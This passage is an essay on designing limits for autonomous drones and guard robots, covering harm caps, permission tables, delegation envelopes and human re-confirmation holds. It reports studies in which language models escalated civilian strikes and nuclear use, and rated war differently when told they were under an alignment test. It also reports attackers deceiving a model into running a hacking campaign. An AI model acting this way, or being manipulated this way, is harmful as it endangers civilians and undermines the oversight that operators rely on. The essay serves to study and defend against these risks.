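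The weakest models were the ones small enough to run on a laptop, and a drone without a communications link would have to carry a similar model. Engineers often compress such models further by storing their numbers less precisely. The strongest compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance to 7.5 percent, and the model still took about 17 seconds to reach a decision.

Missing information made even the best model much worse. Removing 60 percent of the sentences in a scenario lowered Claude's score for decision quality from 0.84 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the facts about civilians were gone but the troop numbers remained, the models often compared only the troop numbers, even though a commander who knows nothing about the civilians near a target has a strong reason to wait.

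Li and colleagues also had five models judge whether plans in 27 of the scenarios were lawful. The models agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average when they had a checklist from military lawyers, and 71.1 percent without it. They wrongly judged 6.2 percent of the lawful plans unlawful with the checklist and 20.0 percent without it. The models were better at applying a written test than at working out proportionality themselves. The sample is small, though, and the study's main results are also weakened because the three models that graded all the plans were among the nine that wrote them.

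Models do better on ordinary legal questions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that they roughly matched people's views of what is reasonable, although their answers varied less, as if they were applying a fixed rule instead of a flexible standard. Uniform answers would make a weapon easier to predict. But if every drone in a fleet runs the same model and its answer is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

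*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how much civilian harm language models accept as a conflict goes on. In each of 90 simulations, one model played six anonymous countries for 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 struck a purely civilian target, such as a hospital, in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. Average expected casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

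These levels don't mean much by themselves. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression, and the casualty figures rest on only three historical cases for each type of target. The increase is more worrying, because nobody had given the models any new permission in the meantime. A limit on harm should therefore be kept outside the model, so that the course of the fighting can't change it.

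Deadlines may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 percent of its games, and none ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

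Payne scored the options on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest score in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, though the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the jump. Even so, expiry times like the 14:45 limit on the tank strike could be risky, because a model may strike harder as time runs out if it treats the end of its permission as a defeat. GPT-5.2 also described one large nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets," so a model may use the language of proportionality without weighing anything.

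*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use than Payne did. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but actually used them in under 2 percent. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. His games lasted 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance of use on every turn would add up to about 28 percent per game. The rest may come from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent who could hit back.

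The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study has no human baseline, so human experts might disagree just as much. But a commander who approves a machine after watching it behave well once can't be sure it will make the same choice again.

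Testing may also change the behavior it is meant to measure. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) had models rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, as the number of civilian victims, the cost and other factors varied. One version of the prompt added a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. If that sentence changes the ratings, as the title indicates, a good test score may not predict what the model does in the field.

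Taken together, the experiments support relying on limits that people write in advance and simple software enforces, rather than on a model's own judgment of what is excessive.

### Bans, caps, weights and least-harm rules

The simplest limit is an absolute ban, which applies whatever the military advantage. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), a design for software that helps run a military checkpoint, includes such a ban. If the system finds that noncombatants may be present, it may only observe and report, and the operator can't override that limit.

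A ban only requires the system to recognize the forbidden situation, but recognition can fail. A hospital may have no markings, or a family may be sitting out of sight in the back of a van. A ban can also forbid too much. Noncombatants are nearly always present at a checkpoint on a public road, so a system strictly barred from using force around them could almost never help stop a truck bomb there. Someone also has to decide how likely a forbidden situation must be before the ban applies.

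A commander can set a cap on expected harm beforehand, such as 0.5 expected injuries among bystanders per strike. The system then has to estimate how many people are near the target, including those it fails to detect, and what the weapon would do to them. The cap ignores military advantage, so a strike can stay under it and still be excessive, for example if the enemy has already abandoned the target. A swarm also needs a limit on total harm, because twenty strikes with 0.4 expected injuries each would all satisfy the cap but together injure eight people on average.

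David Omand explains his idea of commander-set weights, mentioned earlier with the map cells, in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas). He lists the questions a human now has to answer before a strike, including how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians the strike may hurt, whether a less harmful option exists, and whether there is time to wait. The weights commanders gave these considerations would be explicit and logged, so investigators could examine them, which they can't do with a choice a soldier made in three seconds under fire.

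In 2014 Omand chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. He says that advances in AI since then have changed his mind. He doesn't claim that machines can be moral agents, and he accepts that a crowded city is much harder for them than the sea.

Weights let the machine take military advantage into account, but no sensor can measure that advantage. Suppose a commander counts each expected injury as 10 points against a strike. A target worth 50 points then justifies up to five injuries, and one worth 200 points justifies up to 20. If an analyst types 200 instead of 50, the drone will accept four times as much harm even though its software is working correctly. The log would make the mistake easy to find, but only after people had been hurt. A fixed cap of five injuries would have kept the typing error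 from allowing any extra harm.

A least-harm rule makes the system pick the mildest option that would work. Under Article 57(3), an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics with a view to minimizing civilian harm. A guard robot could follow the same principle by speaking before it blocks someone's way.

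Such a rule requires the system to estimate the harm from every option and identify which ones would achieve about the same result. The rule ranks the options but sets no limit on harm, so it fails when they are all bad. By Drinkall's estimates, a strike on a port with both military and civilian uses causes about 19 civilian casualties, and a strike on a railway station causes about 30. A drone that had to choose between them would pick the port, even if 19 casualties were far too many for what the strike would achieve.

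The list of options should therefore always include waiting and leaving. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models picked it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine the other options or attach conditions to them.

### A cap that a crowd breaks in flight

The figures in this example are illustrative. A commander authorizes a drone to destroy a rocket launcher parked beside a market, with a cap of 0.5 expected bystander injuries. The flight takes 60 seconds. In tests, the drone's camera detected 80 percent of the people near a target, and the explosive charge would injure one in ten people within 20 metres. The drone updates its estimate throughout the flight:

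expected injuries = people detected ÷ detection probability × chance of injury

| Time after launch | People detected | Estimated crowd | Expected injuries | Within the cap? | Expected injuries if the camera detects only 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3 | 3.75 | 0.375 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes, just | 1.0 |
| 40 seconds | 6 | 7.5 | 0.75 | No | 1.5 |

The strike is within the cap at launch, but 40 seconds later the camera detects three more people, which puts it over. Because the commander set the cap as a proxy for "excessive," the drone has to cancel or suspend the attack. It is still 600 metres from the target, flying at 30 metres a second, so it has room to turn. It could then circle and recount the people until its authorization expires.

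The last column shows the same flight if the tests were misleading, for instance because the market has awnings and the camera detects only 40 percent of the people there. The strike would have exceeded the cap before the drone took off. The growing crowd would still have made the drone turn away, but if the camera had kept detecting three people, the drone would have attacked with 0.75 expected injuries while its log recorded 0.375.

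A cautious designer would use the low end of the test results. If the camera detected between 60 and 90 percent of people in different places, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.5 expected injuries at launch and about 0.67 after 20 seconds, so the drone would turn away 20 seconds earlier. This margin still isn't enough to account for the awnings, because the cautious estimate at launch would just satisfy the cap when the true figure was 0.75.

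The formula is least reliable when the camera detects nobody, because the estimate is then zero however bad the camera is. If three people are under the awnings and the camera has a 40 percent chance of detecting each of them, it will miss all three about 22 percent of the time, and more often if they are all under the same awning. The drone therefore needs a minimum crowd figure from another source, such as how many people usually visit the market at that hour.

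A limit on expected injuries can also allow a small chance of many injuries. A 5 percent chance of injuring ten people gives 0.5 expected injuries, the same as a 50 percent chance of injuring one. If buses stop next to the launcher, the commander may want a second limit, on the worst plausible outcome, even if it keeps the drone from attacking while the buses are running.

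## Writing the table of permitted actions

A cap on expected injuries limits one action, such as a missile strike. The guard robot in the warehouse yard can take several actions, so it needs a permission table, a written list of those actions and the conditions for taking each one. Police officers and soldiers have worked from simpler lists for decades.

### Ladders of force

The police version is the use-of-force continuum, which ranks kinds of force from mildest to most severe. The example in the National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009) has five levels:

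1. the officer's presence;
2. spoken commands;
3. empty-hand control, from grabs and joint locks to punches and kicks;
4. less-lethal weapons, including batons, pepper spray and electric weapons;
5. lethal force.

Officers are supposed to match the level of force to the situation and may change levels within seconds. Older ladders were more rigid. Purdue (1980), in *Escalation of Police Use of Force*, told officers to begin with words and escalate only if words failed.

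Soldiers at a checkpoint follow similar steps when a car approaches, typically starting with signs and shouting, then using lights and warning shots, and finally shooting at the car or the driver. The time for each step depends on how far away the car is. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 150 metres in about 11 seconds, so four steps get less than three seconds each, and a driver who misses the first signal has little time to notice the second. The steps aren't compulsory. The US Marine Corps definition of non-lethal escalation of force, on DSIAC's *Escalation of Force* page, presumes a right of self-defense and doesn't rule out lethal force.

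The failure of one action should never be enough to permit the next. A sequence that escalates whenever a milder step fails is easy to program, but it is dangerous. The yard robot could warn a man, wait ten seconds, block his way, wait another ten, and then shock him. He might be deaf or wearing headphones, and have done nothing in those 20 seconds to become a greater threat.

### Why many police bodies moved to decision models

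A professor named Gregory Connor drew up the first force continuum in the mid-1970s as a teaching aid. More than 50 models followed, according to Police Magazine's *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?* In the article, Eric Daigle, a lawyer and former officer, argues that continuums misstate the constitutional test and may increase force, because officers follow the steps instead of thinking. San Jose's police began to abandon them in 2000, the FBI in 2002 and the Los Angeles police in 2009.

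The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) teaches a decision model adapted from British policing. Officers collect information, assess the threat, consider their powers and their agency's policy, choose among the options, and then act and reassess. PERF's example is a person with a knife who wants the police to kill them. An officer trained to follow a ladder of force might use an electric weapon and, if that fails, a gun. The decision model teaches the officer to talk, and to slow things down by using distance and cover.

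The ranking itself is also doubtful. *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced* (Mourtgos, Adams and Baty) uses over 700 incidents at one large department to place each kind of force on a scale by how much the suspects had resisted. Pepper spray ranked below physical force such as pushing and punching, while physical force, batons and Tasers were very close together. The paper also reports more than 100 different orderings of force across the United States.

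Ranking weapons by the injuries they cause suggests another order. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,348 incidents from 17 agencies. After adjusting for the circumstances, it estimated that chemical agents, mostly pepper spray, lead to hospitalization or death in 4 percent of cases, electric weapons in 13 percent, impact weapons such as batons in 16 percent, and dogs in 37 percent. The National Institute of Justice's example puts the first three on the same level.

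None of this proves that decision models lead to less force. *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*, a national survey by William Terrill and co-authors, found that just over 80 percent of responding agencies used some kind of continuum. The survey is more than a decade old, but it compared results across policies. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, no approach was ideal or flawed on every outcome.

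A machine's permission table should give each action its own conditions and base the action's severity on injury data rather than on its place in a ranking. The table can also serve as the third step of PERF's model, where the officer consults policy. The robot would repeat all five steps about once a second.

### Fixed rules and a flexible legal test

The US Supreme Court has said that the test for reasonable force is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application," a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) quotes.

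The Court applied that view to a car chase in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), available on Justia. Victor Harris fled from a Georgia deputy who had clocked him speeding, reaching more than 85 miles an hour. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, Deputy Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car from behind. The car ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris quadriplegic. Harris argued that *Garner* had set fixed preconditions for deadly force and that Scott hadn't met them. The Court answered that *Garner* created no "magical on/off switch" and that judges have to work through the facts of each case.

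This is a problem for designers. A program has to either turn on the current or leave it off, so it needs the kind of switch the Court rejected.

But the table can be stricter than the legal test. The Constitution sets the point at which force becomes unlawful, and a police department can tell its officers or its robots to stop well short of it. *Speaking Techniques, Physical Controls, and Personal Body Weapons* (2022), a chapter of a model police policy from the Stanford Center for Racial Justice, lets officers strike someone with their fists or feet only if physical holds don't work, and then only to prevent imminent bodily harm. The Center treats the Court's standard as a minimum and requires officers to exhaust every other option before using force.

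A crude limit is acceptable as long as every action it permits would also be lawful, but such a limit can be hard to write. For example, a rule that allows a shock against anyone who raises a metal bar near another person would also cover a worker lifting a bar onto a shelf beside a colleague. The robot should therefore never be required to use force just because a rule's conditions are met, and a person who approves a shock still has to judge whether it is reasonable.

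Strict limits also leave some people unprotected. Harris argued that everyone would have been safe if the police had given up the chase. The Court replied that they "need not have taken that chance and hoped for the best," because innocent motorists were at risk and Harris had created the danger. A police machine that may never ram a car has to take that chance every time. Some drivers will slow down once nobody is chasing them, but others will hit someone. Whoever writes the limit should estimate both the injuries it prevents and those it allows.

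### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a compact way to write such limits for AI agents. They define a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an institution has authorized in advance:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

A is the set of all actions available to the system, a is one of those actions, and ∧ means "and." The Greek letters stand for four yes-or-no tests, called predicates, and an action is inside the envelope D only if it passes all of them. If the robot is considering whether to block the man in the yard, the tests are:

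- **Semantic (σ):** Is this what the person asked for? Blocking the man is part of stopping the intruder, but blocking the second person isn't.
- **Evidentiary (ε):** Does the action rest on acceptable, fresh information? A live camera image would pass. The guard's look at the man's hands two minutes ago would not.
- **Procedural (π):** Is the system using the permitted method? For example, the robot must have spoken to him first.
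- **Institutional (ι):** Has someone with the necessary authority allowed it? The guard can allow blocking inside the fence but not out in the street.

The system acts by itself inside the envelope, asks a person at the boundary, and outside the envelope either refers the matter to a person or does nothing. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a program that rebooks business trips may hold a domestic fare that costs up to $200 more than the old one. It asks about an increase close to that cap, and it may not change an international trip without approval.

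The formula doesn't show where the boundary is, because an action either passes all four tests or it doesn't. A second version of the formula replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability:

Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is a score for the severity of the action, and α is the confidence the system needs before it may act. The required confidence cannot fall as severity rises, so a shock requires at least as much confidence as a warning. A designer can treat a band just below the threshold as the boundary, where the system asks a human. If blocking requires 90 percent confidence, the robot could ask the guard when its confidence is between 75 and 90 percent, and leave the man alone below that.

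Because all four tests must be met, the robot needs more confidence in each one than the overall threshold requires. If its errors are independent, a robot that is 97 percent confident in each test is only about 89 percent confident in all four, so it is not allowed to block anyone. To be 99 percent confident overall, it would need to be about 99.75 percent confident in each.

Armesto and Kolb report no experiment, so nobody knows yet how well the envelope works in practice. They also acknowledge that a harmful policy can authorize harmful actions, because the envelope shows only whether an action is within the rules.

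### A table for the guard robot

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Severity is a score from 0 to 100, and confidence is the probability that the action passes all four tests.

| Action | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Required confidence | Longest single use | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and record | 0 | Mostly, by deleting the recording | None | As long as the person is in the yard | No |
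| Speak or warn | 1 | Mostly | 50 percent | 30 seconds | No |
| Follow inside the yard | 2 | Partly, by backing off | 70 percent | 5 minutes | No |
| Block the way | 5 | Partly, by moving aside | 90 percent | 60 seconds | No |
| Electric shock | 40 | No | 99 percent | 5 seconds | Yes, for every shock |
| Lethal force | 100 | No | No level is enough | None | Barred even with approval |

The robot doesn't have to work through the rows in order. If a man runs at a worker, the robot can block him without following him first. The last row is there so that nobody can treat silence as permission.

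The table needs separate columns for reversibility and approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorized it. If a man falls and loses a tooth after a shock, a guard's approval may make the shock legitimate, but it doesn't make the injury reversible.

Each approval should cover only one row. Deputy Scott asked his supervisor for permission to use a maneuver that would spin Harris's car to a stop. The supervisor told him to "take him out," and Scott rammed the car instead. The Court considered only whether the ramming was reasonable. A constitutional test may therefore not catch a difference between what a supervisor approved and what happened, so the permission table has to prevent one.

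The table's limits, like a cap on harm, belong outside the software that chooses the robot's actions. Safin and Balta call one way of doing this "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects any request beyond its limits. The shock device's controller would cut the current after five seconds, even if the main program's command was for ten. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, adds that an enemy who can feed an AI model false information may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed. It is much harder to get a forbidden action past a separate check this way.

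The approval rule for shocks has a drawback, since a man can swing a metal bar long before the guard's eight seconds are up. In the meantime, the robot can drive between him and the worker, which the table permits without approval. If that doesn't work, the worker may get hurt while the robot waits.

### How often the robot would be wrong

A department might find that drawback unacceptable and let the robot decide alone, but only when someone is attacking a person within reach. The department would then depend heavily on the confidence threshold.

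Suppose the robot has 1,000 encounters, and 20 of them involve such an attack. Before delivery, its maker tested it on videos, half of which showed real attacks. With the threshold at 90 percent, the robot detected 90 percent of the attacks and mistook 10 percent of the harmless scenes for attacks, so 90 percent of its alarms were correct. With the threshold at 99 percent, it detected 60 percent of the attacks and mistook 0.6 percent of the harmless scenes, so 99 percent of its alarms were correct. On the videos, the share of correct alarms therefore matched the threshold in both cases.

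expected wrongful shocks = harmless encounters × false-alarm rate

| Per 1,000 encounters (illustrative) | 90 percent threshold | 99 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the robot responds to | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Attacks it misses | 2 | 8 |
| Wrongful shocks | 980 × 0.10 = 98 | 980 × 0.006 ≈ 6 |
| Share of all shocks that are wrongful | 84 percent | 33 percent |

The higher threshold prevents about 92 wrongful shocks but leaves six more attacks unanswered. If the robot's shocks hospitalized or killed people as often as those in the data from Petersen and colleagues, the wrongful ones would hospitalize or kill about 13 people at the lower threshold and fewer than one at the higher.

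Even at the 99 percent threshold, a third of the shocks would hit people who had attacked nobody, because attacks are much rarer in the yard than in the test videos. For 99 percent of its shocks to be correct while it still responded to 12 attacks, the robot could raise only about one false alarm in every 8,000 harmless encounters. The department should therefore ask how the maker measured confidence, and on what mix of scenes, before putting any number in the table.

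The same 10 percent false-alarm rate would be tolerable for a spoken order, since 98 people would only hear an order they didn't need. This is the main reason to require more confidence for more severe actions.

### Harm from steps that are each permitted

The robot can obey every row of the table and still do something nobody approved. It could block the man for 60 seconds, roll back for one second, and block him again. If it repeated this for half an hour, it would have detained him almost continuously.

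Oktenli sees the same danger in military systems, which may string together hundreds of small decisions a minute. A check that looks at each action alone can't see where the sequence leads. Armesto and Kolb add a further test, G, which applies to the sequence as a whole:

sequence allowed = every step is inside the envelope ∧ G(sequence)

G can cover the order of the steps, their combined risk and who approved what. In one of the paper's examples, a company lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow.

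For the robot, G can be a running total. Each minute of an action, or part of a minute, costs its severity score, and the total for one person may not exceed 20 in a night without a new human decision:

| Step | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Follow for five minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Block for one minute | 5 | 15 |
| Block for another minute | 5 | 20 |
| Block a third time | 5 | 25, so the robot must ask first |

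A shock has a score of 40, which exceeds the limit by itself. Speaking has a score of 1, but it should not count toward the limit. Otherwise, a robot that had reached the limit might have to skip the warning before an approved shock.

The total has to be counted per person, not per robot, or three robots could each use a full allowance on the same man. This is harder to apply if a robot loses sight of the man and later finds someone who might be him. A cautious design would carry over the allowance already used but not the suspicion, so that a mistake about identity never leads to more force.

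A running total misses some risks. Two robots approaching a man from both sides of a narrow passage may use few points, but they could easily frighten him into grabbing a weapon, so the table should ban that combination outright. Mistakes also add up across people. If the robot blocks ten people and is exactly 90 percent sure each time, it has about a 65 percent chance of wrongly blocking at least one, assuming its errors are independent. The running total for each person doesn't include this combined risk, so the department also has to count mistakes across the whole site.

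### When the robot must reduce force

The old ladders mostly describe how to escalate. PERF quotes Cathy Lanier, a former police chief in Washington, DC, on how to de-escalate. If a traffic stop turns tense and nobody is in immediate danger, the officer can step back, because the police already have the driver's details and can get a warrant and make the arrest later. The yard robot is often in the same position. Once it has a clear recording of the man's face, little is lost by letting him run out through the gate.

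The robot should lose its permission for an action as soon as any of these things happens:

- its confidence falls below the level the action requires;
- the time limit or the running total runs out;
- the person surrenders, or leaves without threatening anyone;
- a sensor or radio link that the action depends on fails.

It should then drop to the mildest action that deals with whatever threat remains, even if that means skipping several rows. If the man drops the bar two seconds into a shock, the robot should stop the current at once and go back to observing. It should also call for medical help if he seems hurt. The *National Consensus Policy on Use of Force* (2020), which 11 police organizations drew up, requires officers to provide medical care as soon as the scene is safe.

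The robot should lose a permission quickly and regain it slowly. If its confidence is 91, 89 and 92 percent in successive seconds, a single 90 percent threshold would make it block the man, release him and block him again. A simple restoration rule would require ten straight seconds above 90 percent before the robot may block him again, and a new human decision before another shock. The wait should apply only if the robot is relying on the same grounds that failed. If the man suddenly runs at a worker, the robot has a new reason to block him and shouldn't have to wait.

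## Placing the points where a human must confirm again

The guard robot's permission table requires it to ask before every shock. The table is less useful when the robot is doing something it is already allowed to do, such as blocking a doorway, while the facts behind the guard's approval are changing. Before handover, someone has to decide which of those changes should make the robot ask the guard to confirm again, and the robot must be able to detect each one.

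### What should trigger a new decision

Seven kinds of change are good candidates:

| Trigger | Example in the yard | Why a person should decide again |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten minutes have passed since the guard pressed the button | Facts go out of date even if no sensor reports a change |
| Crossed boundary | The man runs through the gate | The guard's authority ends at the fence |
| Changed target | The robot loses the man and finds someone who looks like him | The guard approved action against one person |
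| Higher force level | The next option is a shock | Approving a mild action doesn't involve judging whether a severe one is justified |
| Surrender or injury | The man raises his hands, or falls and doesn't get up | The reason for using force may have ended |
| New bystanders | Someone walks up and stands next to him | Nobody has considered the risk to this person |
| Weaker evidence | Headlights dazzle the camera | The robot may no longer know the facts that the approval depends on |

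Unlike the other confirmation points, surrender or injury should make the robot stop using force at once, without asking. A person should decide only whether it may start again. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a design for software agents that repeat the same tasks, similarly requires a human to authorize each move toward more autonomy but not moves toward less.

Elapsed time is the only trigger that requires just a clock, so it still works when the cameras fail. Directive 3000.09 names two limits, time and area, in its rule that a weapon must stop or request human input. Whoever writes the authorization has to add the other triggers.

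Some triggers also need their own threshold. On a busy street, a robot that asked about every new bystander would be asking almost constantly. It could instead ask only about people who come within ten metres of the man, or close enough for its most severe permitted action to hurt them.

### Asking by schedule or by event

A system can request confirmation at fixed intervals or in response to events. Fixed intervals are simple and limit how old an approval can get, but they can take up a lot of the guard's time. If a robot requests confirmation every 30 seconds and the guard needs eight seconds for each answer, an hour-long encounter takes 16 minutes of the guard's time. Four robots would need 64 minutes of answers per hour, which is more than one guard can give.

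Asking by event takes much less of the person's time, since three changes in an hour take only 24 seconds to answer. But the robot can ask only about changes it detects. If it detects each change 90 percent of the time and its misses are independent, it will catch all three only about 73 percent of the time.

Slow changes are especially easy to miss. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) measures how one set of rules restricts software agents. The restriction depends on how fast an agent's readiness score falls, not how low it gets, so a slow enough decline never triggers it. A robot with the same flaw would react to a floodlight going out but not to fog that thickens over half an hour.

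The two methods work best together. The robot can ask about events as they happen and also ask every five minutes regardless. The scheduled questions would take the guard 96 seconds an hour, and a human would look at any missed change within five minutes plus the time it takes to answer.

### The hold, step by step

A hold is a bounded wait for re-confirmation. For the yard robot it could work like this:

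1. The robot suspends the step it was about to take. It may continue a milder action if that action still meets its own conditions.
2. It sends the guard a request that names one action, one person and the trigger.
3. The guard sees the live picture, what has changed since the last approval, a countdown, and what the robot will do if nobody answers.
4. The guard approves, refuses, takes over the controls or orders a full stop.
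5. If ten seconds pass without an answer, the robot stops.

The third step resembles the Department of Defense directive's requirement that the operator's interface for weapons be readily understandable, for instance by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Operators can't use silence as an answer unless they know what the system will do if they don't respond.

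The fifth step matters most. In the Modern War Institute article that also warned about strings of small decisions, Burak Oktenli argues that before any high-stakes action, a system should wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrives. The reason is that machines act faster than people. If a system acts by default while someone reviews its actions, anything it finishes before that person can react is unauthorized, even though a human was officially supervising.

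"Stop" also needs a definition, because a machine that simply freezes can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that receive commands from a language model, lets the robot take a few emergency actions without further approval, including stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. The yard robot would cut any current, move out of the man's way and keep recording.

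Ten seconds gives the guard two more than the usual eight. A longer hold would catch more late answers, but the guard would be more likely to approve something that is no longer happening. A moving machine also has to ask early enough to be able to turn away:

distance at which to ask = speed × length of hold + distance needed to turn away

A hypothetical drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres during a ten-second hold. If it needs another 150 metres to turn, it must send its request at least 450 metres from the target. On a 60-second flight, it must send the request within the first 45 seconds, and any later change can only make it turn away.

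Sending a request doesn't fix the problem that caused it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for high-risk AI agents, says that a qualified reviewer must resolve the failure or take responsibility for going ahead under a recorded policy. If the robot asks because headlights have dazzled its camera, the guard could check another camera. A guard who approves without looking has taken on the robot's uncertainty without resolving it, and the record should show that. The robot also shouldn't keep asking until somebody gives in. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which treats failure as a normal part of a robot's work, allows retries only within a fixed budget. Two requests for the same action seem enough, after which the guard would have to raise the matter.

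### Why the check belongs outside the model

An AI model that proposes an action could also check whether the action needs approval, but false information can make that check wrong. Oktenli warned of this in connection with the permission table. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that state-linked attackers had tricked its model into treating a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations as an authorized defensive exercise. The model did most of the work in the campaign, and its own safeguards didn't stop it because the false information made the work appear allowed.

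Oktenli would therefore put the binding check outside the model, ideally in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. Such a check can be very simple, because it doesn't have to know why the model proposed something. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to control robots whose models nobody can inspect, gives an example from a warehouse aisle. The check compares the free space ahead with the distance the robot needs to stop:

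stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + safety margin

Suppose the guard robot rolls toward the man at 2 metres a second, reacts in half a second, brakes at 2 metres a second squared and has a margin of half a metre. It travels 1 metre while reacting and 1 metre while braking, so with the margin it needs 2.5 metres. If its sensors measure the man at 2.8 metres away but could be wrong by 0.4 metres, the check must use 2.4 metres and block the move, regardless of the model's confidence.

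The separate check can crash, so the system also needs a default for when that happens. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for software agents, denies the action if the checker crashes or takes too long, and it never treats a lost connection as permission. AuthGuard-R warns that a robot's controller might carry out the model's raw command if the checking program is down, so every command to the motors has to pass through the check.

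A separate check can also be deceived. If it uses the same camera as the model, a decoy may fool both. Limits on time, area and the number of shocks resist deception well because they need little more than a clock, a position and a counter. Recognizing a surrender is harder because the check then needs its own model. That second model should at least use a different sensor and be able to stop force but not start it.

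### When stopping could be fatal

If a system pauses for human confirmation and does nothing when none comes, the people it should protect may die when weapons are already on their way. Suppose eight missiles are flying toward a ship at 300 metres a second, and its radar detects them 15 kilometres out, which gives the crew 50 seconds. An operator who needs eight seconds per missile can approve only six responses in that time, so two missiles will arrive while the defense is still waiting for permission. These figures are illustrative, but faster missiles or larger salvos make the problem worse.

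The objection is right about this case, so the system should ask the captain earlier. The captain can switch on a defensive mode for 30 minutes, limited to fast objects heading for the ship, while an operator watches. During those 30 minutes, the defense continues unless the operator stops it. A human must confirm again to renew the mode, so the system should ask several minutes before it expires. If an attack is under way when the mode is due to expire, the mode should stay on until the attack ends.

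In this mode, the system should still hold fire on an object that is slowing down, turning away or sending a friendly identification signal, even if it keeps shooting at the others. Such an object doesn't fit what the captain approved.

This exception should depend on whether the delay itself is likely to kill someone. A looser test, such as whether seconds matter, would be easy to stretch because almost any commander can say they do. If a tank gets away during a ten-second wait for confirmation, the commander usually loses only an opportunity, and in most attacks the commander also chose when to begin. When a ship is defending itself against a missile, the enemy sets the deadline and people aboard could die.

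### Losing a permission quickly and regaining it slowly

In another Modern War Institute article, Oktenli describes a drone circling inside an area its commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke hides the ground. The drone correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then a single good position update arrives. If the software recovers by reversing the steps it took as conditions worsened, the drone may regain full permission to attack, although little else has improved.

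Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When a required condition fails, the permission ends at once. It returns only after good evidence has persisted, a separate source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

Without such a rule, the system can start flapping. The robot, for example, might keep blocking and releasing the man because its confidence hovers around 90 percent. Engineers prevent this in other machines with hysteresis, which sets different conditions for switching on and off. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may start the heating at 19 and stop it at 21. The robot could similarly lose its permission to block below 90 percent and regain it only above 95 percent.

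Permissions can also return in stages. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for automated retail systems, has four levels of autonomy, from no automatic action to bounded independence. A serious security violation can move the system directly to the lowest level. It then moves back up one level at a time, after sustained good evidence and a fix for the cause of the failure. For the robot, this would mean following the man for a while before blocking his way again.

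Persistence and independence protect against different problems. Fifteen good readings in a row make it unlikely that the robot is reacting to a flicker. They do little against a decoy, because a mannequin that looks like a man in the first frame will look like one in the other 14. A heat sensor would reveal the mannequin. Waiting for repeated readings is therefore enough when the designer worries mainly about bad weather, but a designer who expects an enemy to use decoys needs a second kind of sensor or a person to check.

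A restored permission should also depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose the guard sees the man raise the bar over a worker and approves a shock, but the man drops the bar before the robot gets into position. The approval is three seconds old and hasn't expired, but the reason for it is gone. Oktenli wants the mechanism that carries out an action to check whether the sensor data, target track, navigation, software version and policy are still the ones the approval was based on. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) calls acting without this check "execution under stale authority". It proposes working out the permission again at the moment of action, halting if that fails, and resuming only when the permission can be established.

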